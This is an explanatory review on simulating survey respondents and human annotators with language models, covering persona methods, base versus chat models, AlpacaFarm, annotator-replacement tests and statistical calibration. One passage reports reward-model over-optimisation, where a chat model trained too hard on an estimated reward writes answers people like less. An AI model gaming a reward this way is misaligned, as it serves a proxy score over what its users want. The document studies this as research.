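*Latent-Predisposition Personas* introduces a method of the same name that is meant to create lasting differences between simulated respondents. It randomly assigns each respondent a level of interest in politics, priorities among six basic values, and issues on which the person departs from the party line. People with little interest in politics depart from it more often. The method then makes each person's answers more consistent and adjusts them so that the totals, and usually the figures for each party, match a real survey.

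The team compared the methods at the same level of consistency, 90 percent of the human level, so that no method could gain an advantage from noisier answers. The new method had the lowest error in correlations in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. On the 14-question survey with Qwen, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second human sample. A control that gave simulated people random hobbies and routines had an error of 2.10 on the same survey, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the gain. Across the six combinations, the new method closed between 18 and 66 percent of the gap between the best alternative and the second human sample.

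The results for GPT-6.1-Sol were less clear. The method beat the alternatives when the researchers corrected only the national totals (2.47 against 3.91), but not when they also corrected the figures for each party (2.22 against 1.91). Simulated respondents still overreact to arguments. In one experiment, news-style messages moved real opinion by 0.10 standard deviations, but they moved Qwen's ordinary simulated respondents by 0.64 and the improved ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

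### Using a base model

Base models avoid the exaggerated differences, but they are not very accurate. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested each model both by collecting answers from simulated individuals and by asking it for the percentages directly. The figures are total variation distances from the Pew results, and an even split across the options would score 0.271.

| | Individuals, base | Individuals, chat | Percentages, base | Percentages, chat |
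|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

When simulating individuals, the base models were far better than the chat versions but about as accurate as an even split. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, beating the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons, so their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6, asked for percentages, had the smallest error, at 0.142. A researcher who only needs totals should ask a strong chat model for them, while one who needs answers from simulated individuals should use a base model. The companies that make the strongest models do not release base versions, so outsiders cannot check whether the pattern holds for those models.

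### Stereotypes of people in the past

All these measurements come from recent surveys, so we can only infer what they imply for 1936. There are several reasons to expect the errors for that year to be larger and harder to detect.

Old polls contain few members of many groups. African Americans made up 1.9 percent of respondents in the early Gallup surveys that Robinson examined. That would be about 28 people in a poll of 1,500, and even a random sample of 28 has a margin of error of around 18 points. If a model put Black Americans' approval of working wives 15 points too low, researchers could not detect the error with such a poll. Women and Southerners are better groups to test because most files with individual answers include enough of them.

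Party labels are another likely source of error. The parties divided Americans differently in 1936 than they do today, and many Democrats were white Southerners. A model that relies too heavily on party when it simulates modern voters may also apply modern partisan positions to the Democrats of 1936. Historians could check this by comparing Southern and Northern Democrats in the corrected Gallup files. A model that gives both groups the same answers is probably relying on the party label.

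The remedies also need information that may not be available for past periods. Stable quirks improve the connections between opinions, but the method takes its totals from a real survey, so it cannot estimate the answer to a question that nobody asked. It also assigns the quirks at random, but a Democrat's departures from the party line in 1940 probably depended on region. Life stories written by a present-day model describe present-day lives. A period-bounded model could write new ones, but without careful selection many of the narrators would probably be educated men, like the speakers Breen got from Talkie.

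Period-bounded models also come in base and chat versions. If they follow the pattern of the modern pairs, the base version of Talkie will understate the differences between men and women, and the chat version will exaggerate them. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to do, since both versions could answer the same questions with the same backstories.

In a present-day model's training text, people who lived in 1936 are also a group described mostly by outsiders. Much of the material about a housewife of that year comes from later historians, novelists and film-makers, who often chose her to make a point about how times had changed. The design that Wang and colleagues used could measure the effect. Researchers would ask present-day volunteers to answer as they imagine people of 1936 would have, then compare the model's answers with the volunteers' answers and with letters or interviews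 from the 1930s on the same subjects. If the model's answers were closer to the volunteers', it would be reproducing present-day ideas about the period.

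## Using simulated annotators in alignment research

A simulated annotator is a language model that supplies the ratings or preferences a human annotator would otherwise give. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, use them to train and test those systems. The errors that simulated survey respondents make could therefore end up in systems that many people use.

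To train a chat model on preferences, developers have it write two answers to the same request and ask an annotator which is better. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A simulated annotator can make the choices instead of a person. It can also judge whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's reply is unsafe, which spares people from reading harmful text. The most ambitious use is to simulate a diverse public. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which tries to serve people with conflicting values, may apply silicon sampling to chatbot replies instead of survey questions, giving a model many personas and collecting a preference from each.

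### Adding noise on purpose

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early simulator of human annotators, showed why disagreement between annotators matters. It was designed to let researchers compare training methods without paying people for every experiment. GPT-4 with a single prompt seemed good enough at first, since it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65 percent of the time, almost as often as another human did (66 percent).

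GPT-4 was much too consistent. When the team compared single annotations with the majority of three others from the same source, the average error was 0.35 for humans and 0.10 for GPT-4. The team therefore created 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts to imitate differences between people, and reversed 25 percent of the choices at random to imitate people's inconsistency. This raised the error to 0.43.

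The noise affected training. A reward model only estimates what annotators like, so training a chat model too far to raise its score leads it to write answers that people like less. This over-optimisation occurred with human choices and the noisy simulated ones, but not with GPT-4's. A researcher using GPT-4 alone would have concluded that training could safely go on much longer.

Randomly reversing some of the simulated annotators' choices imitates how much people disagree, but not what they disagree about. A reversal is as likely on a request for a recipe as on a question about abortion, where real people would disagree far more. The human annotators did not represent the public either. The team hired 16 of 34 crowdworkers, choosing those who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70 percent of the time.

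The simulator worked very well for ranking training methods. Its ranking of eleven systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human data, or 0.94 when only the systems the team had trained were included. It was much worse as a source of training data for a finished model. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of a fixed reference model.

| Source of the preference labels | Preferred by people |
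|---|---|
| Human annotators | 55% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
| Noisy simulated annotators | 43% |

The more realistic annotators thus produced the worse model, because a reward model learns less from noisy labels.

More recent projects try to represent particular people or countries. *PLURAL* (2026) generates preference data from answers to an international values survey. In one test, 5,000 examples based on invented Indian personas improved a model, but 5,000 based on Indian survey answers improved it more. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) starts with AI-generated labels and collects human labels for the people the simulator represents badly. In its tests on role-play data, human labels chosen this way for 20 percent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on labels the paper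 treats as ground truth.

### From polls to annotation

The survey results suggest an argument against using simulated annotators. Simulated respondents vary too little, give stereotyped answers and mix opinions from different years. A simulated annotator is the same kind of model given the same kind of description, so it should make the same errors when it rates a text, and a chat model trained on its ratings should learn them. Each step of this argument needs its own evidence.

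Simulated annotators also lack variety, as GPT-4's score of 0.10 shows. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also cites work by Bagdon and colleagues in which repeated runs of one model could not easily replace the varied judgements of several people. Whether this lack of variety is a fault depends on the purpose. Consistency helps a developer who wants one correct label per text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food. But estimating how many people a joke would offend requires annotations that vary as people's judgements do.

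Simulated annotators could plausibly reflect dated values, but this is largely untested. Views on what is offensive change over the years, and the usual test cannot reveal a lag because it compares a model with labels collected only once. Human labels also age, so if a model disagrees with labels from 2018, the labels may be out of date rather than the model.

There is some evidence that training passes on simulated annotators' errors. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* compared models trained on human preference labels with models trained on GPT's labels. In most pairs, the model trained on human labels was at least as accurate at simulating different countries' values. Neither kind of training made accuracy more even across countries.

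Simulating annotators is easier than simulating past poll respondents in two ways. First, the text an annotator judges often contains most of the information needed to judge it. A question about working wives doesn't indicate how a particular Baptist in Ohio will answer it, but annotators will rarely disagree about a review that complains of cold soup and a rude waiter. Second, developers can buy new human labels at any time, while nobody can interview more people from 1936.

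Annotators, like poll respondents, can choose an answer without preferring it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotators have no real preference between the answers they compare and choose one because the task requires it. Better simulation would not solve this problem, because a simulated annotator could match those choices perfectly without representing anything people want. The paper suggests using the consistency of a person's answers to separate strong preferences from weak or absent ones.

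### What a demographic description adds

The argument from polls is strongest where a developer gives the annotator a persona, a method that has been tested directly. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) gave 17 models the gender, race, age, education and politics of annotators and asked how such a person would label a text. The texts came from seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance on political issues.

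The descriptions changed many labels, more than 80 percent of them in the most extreme case, but they improved accuracy by at most eight points. When the team predicted individual annotators' labels from their real profiles, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 43 to 44 percent on toxicity and from 34 to 37 percent on sentiment. No text changed its label in every model, and rewording the prompt made a large difference. A changed label is therefore poor evidence that a model has adopted someone's point of view. (For five of the datasets the team had no profiles and borrowed them from the annotators of another, so only the remaining two can show whether a description fits the person.)

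These models were old and had not been trained for the task. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether training would help. They used 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 American annotators judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from the text alone, the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an ID number for the person.

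Demographics improved the predictions for annotators who were also in the training data, and identification numbers improved them much more. Neither helped noticeably with new annotators. An identification number could not help with people the model had never seen, but demographics should have, if the model had learned how they relate to ratings.

The team then separated annotators with a unique combination of characteristics from those with a common one, and found that the improvement was concentrated among the first group. A description that fits only one person in the data identifies that person, so the model had learned how that person rates texts and almost nothing about the groups that person belongs to. Anyone who tests a persona method on the annotators it was trained on will therefore overestimate how well it represents other people.

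Later work points the same way:

- *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that different personas gave nearly the same labels on two tasks, and that the persona closest to a group was often not the one describing it.
- *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used simulated labels to estimate groups' average ratings. Persona prompting failed for some of the groups it was meant to represent, such as people over 50, and in several cases the confidence intervals never contained the true value.
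- *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) measured whose content-moderation labels were closest to those of language models. With the models' profiles taken from any of three datasets, they were furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. With a fourth dataset, the pattern varied from model to model.

Researchers can detect some failures of simulated annotators before paying for a large human sample. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models rate, on a six-point scale, how much a false or misleading claim might harm particular groups. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person. If simulated men average 2 and simulated women average 4, the average person's rating can't be 5. But the average person's rating fell between those of men and women on at least 80 percent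 of the claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt.

This check is harsh on models whose simulated men and women give similar answers. If the answers for men, women and the average person all vary at random around the same value, the average person's will fall in the middle only about a third of the time. The team's other check avoids this problem by comparing the gap between men and women with earlier research, which predicts no gap on harmless statements such as "A circle is round" and a clear one on claims about abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 produced a gap of 3.42 points on abortion and 0.45 on the harmless statements, while GPT-4 produced almost no gap on either.

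### Tests for replacing annotators

A developer cannot judge from accuracy alone whether a model can replace human annotators, because people disagree with each other too. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed comparing the model with each human annotator in turn. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items they have labelled.

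1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well, and the share on which the annotator did.
3. Subtract an allowance from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more. The team used 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
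4. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than what remains.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference training, in which experts compare two conversations with chatbots. Each expert compared only about 82 pairs, so a larger sample might have given a different result.

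The test favors the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that on tasks with fixed categories, a model that always gives the majority's label gets the best possible score. Such a model represents nobody in the minority, just like one that answers "disapprove" for every American of 1936. That is acceptable for finding a single label, but survey researchers try to avoid losing minority views in this way. The paper offers a modified version of the test for tasks where those views matter.

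The original test also needs the same people to label many of the same items, which crowdwork seldom provides. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their method repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's and measures how well the three agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model passes if it is statistically clear that

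agreement with the model > human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).

If people agree at 0.60, for example, agreement has to stay above 0.56 when the model is included in the group. The allowed drop grows as people agree less. When human agreement is below 0.1, even a model that answers at random can pass, so the team recommends the test only for tasks where human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fall below 0.2.

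The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35 percent) passed. Using each model's best prompt raised this to 47 percent, but part of that gain may be luck, since a model then had up to five chances to pass. The task mattered more than the model. Every text model passed on restaurant reviews, while none passed with the default prompt on persuasiveness, hate speech or loneliness.

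In the chatbot safety results, an overall pass can hide failures within particular groups. Four models passed with their best prompts when the team pooled all the annotators, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups when the team repeated the test by age, education, gender and race. Gemini-3.1-Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx annotators. A model tested in 13 groups could fail in one by chance, but a failure by all three in the same group is harder to dismiss, even though they were compared with the same people.

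### Correcting simulated labels with human ones

A model that fails these tests can still be useful if a researcher measures its errors. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chatbot replies and a simulated annotator marks 12 percent as unsafe. People then label a random 200 of them and mark 18 percent as unsafe, while the simulated annotator marked 13 percent of the same 200. The simulated figure is five points too low on the replies with both kinds of label, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 17 percent:

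corrected mean = mean of all simulated labels + mean of (human − simulated) on items with both.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this method and related ones, which it calls statistical calibration. The simulated labels can be inaccurate or biased, as long as people label a random sample of the items, or one with known chances of selection, and the model was not trained on those human labels.

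The simple correction can waste information when the simulated labels are poor. A better version starts from the human labels and gives the simulated ones a weight, w:

corrected mean = human mean + w × (mean of all simulated labels − simulated mean on items with both).

With w = 1 this is the formula above, and with w = 0 it ignores the model. The best weight depends on r, the correlation between human and simulated labels on the same items. When there are many more simulated labels than human ones, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate from σ²/n to (1 − r²) × σ²/n, where n is the number of human labels and σ² is their variance. The corrected estimate is as precise as one from n / (1 − r²) human labels alone. For 200 human labels and a correlation of 0.5, that is 200 / 0.75, or about 267 labels.

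| Correlation | Worth of 200 human labels, best weight | Worth with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that human and simulated labels have the same variance. In that case, the simple formula is no more precise than using the human labels alone when the correlation is 0.5, and less precise when it is lower.

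In practice, simulated labels have added only modest precision when they stood for people's opinions or decisions. Hullman and colleagues cite an application by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 percent. For a simple average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Another application, to two large surveys, gained up to 14 percent. Hullman and colleagues expect larger gains in labelling texts and images, where people agree more.

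The correction fixes the overall average but not the individual labels, so a developer who trains a reward model on the 10,000 simulated labels still trains it on their errors. It also doesn't fix the averages for separate groups, which each need their own human labels. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* proposes collecting more human labels from the groups that models represent worst.

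None of this works for a question that nobody asked at the time, because the correction needs human answers to the same question from the same population. A researcher might instead use the model's error on a question that Gallup did ask in 1936, but this assumes that the model is wrong by the same amount and in the same direction on both questions. That assumption can fail even for closely related questions, as it did for the simulated film characters.

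### Exploratory and confirmatory use

Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from research that tests them. In exploratory research, a simulation can help researchers choose a question, a design or a training method, and they then use human data to check whether the choice was right. Dubois and colleagues intended their simulator for this use, since a training method that does well in simulation can be rerun with human labels.

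Confirmatory work has to support a conclusion about people. Researchers often show that a model matches human data on some questions and then trust it on others, but this doesn't guarantee anything about its errors on the new ones. Even highly accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues that the paper cites, labels that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimated relationship by roughly 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when errors are related to what the researcher is studying. For example, if a simulated annotator mislabels slang as hostile and young people use more slang, a study comparing age groups will overstate how often young people write offensive comments.

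Exploratory use has risks too. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects found in people, but also showed effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas work. At those rates, about 8 of the 10 would pass the simulation, but so would about 75 of the other 90. Only about one in ten of the ideas that passed would work, no better than before the screening. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better than accepting or rejecting them, as it did for training methods.

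Historians can use simulated respondents in the same exploratory way. If simulated farm women of 1936 are more favourable to working wives than simulated city women are, that is a reason to look in the Gallup files or in letters, but it isn't yet a finding about real farm women.

### Deciding what to check and when to stop

Researchers first need to decide whether the project requires one label per text or the range of people's judgements, since a model can pass the check for one and fail the check for the other. A replacement test is suitable if the project requires single labels. If it requires the range, researchers should compare the model's full distribution of answers with people's within each group that matters, for example using the Wasserstein distance.

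The human annotators should come from the population that the labels are meant to represent, and the items should be a random sample of those the model will actually label. About 100 items with at least three human labels each are a reasonable start, with three labels per item from every group that the researcher wants to test separately. A researcher who is comparing several prompts should choose between them on other items, because a prompt chosen on the test items may have scored well there by chance. A few annotators should also relabel some items after a week or two. If they often change their minds, imitating their labels more closely is not worthwhile.

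The researcher has to repeat the validation whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of text changes. People should also label a small random sample from each new batch. Their labels supply the data for the correction and give some warning if the error is growing, but this check is not very sensitive. If humans and the model disagree on a quarter of the items, the average gap measured on 200 items has a margin of error of about seven points, and the difference in that gap between two such batches has a margin of about ten, so a slow drift will show up only after several batches.

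The researcher should decide in advance what result would end the use of simulated labels. If the model fails for any group whose views the project claims to represent, simulated labels should not be used for that group, even if the model passes overall. Human agreement below 0.2 is a reason to revise the instructions or study the disagreement before automating the labeling. The savings may also be too small to justify simulated labels. Dubois and colleagues put the price of human labels at $300 per thousand. At that price, the 67 extra labels gained at a correlation of 0.5 are worth only $20, even if the simulated labels are free. For a simple average, it would often be easier to buy 67 more human labels. Simulated labels become more attractive when each human label requires an expert, or when reading the material would harm the people who label it.
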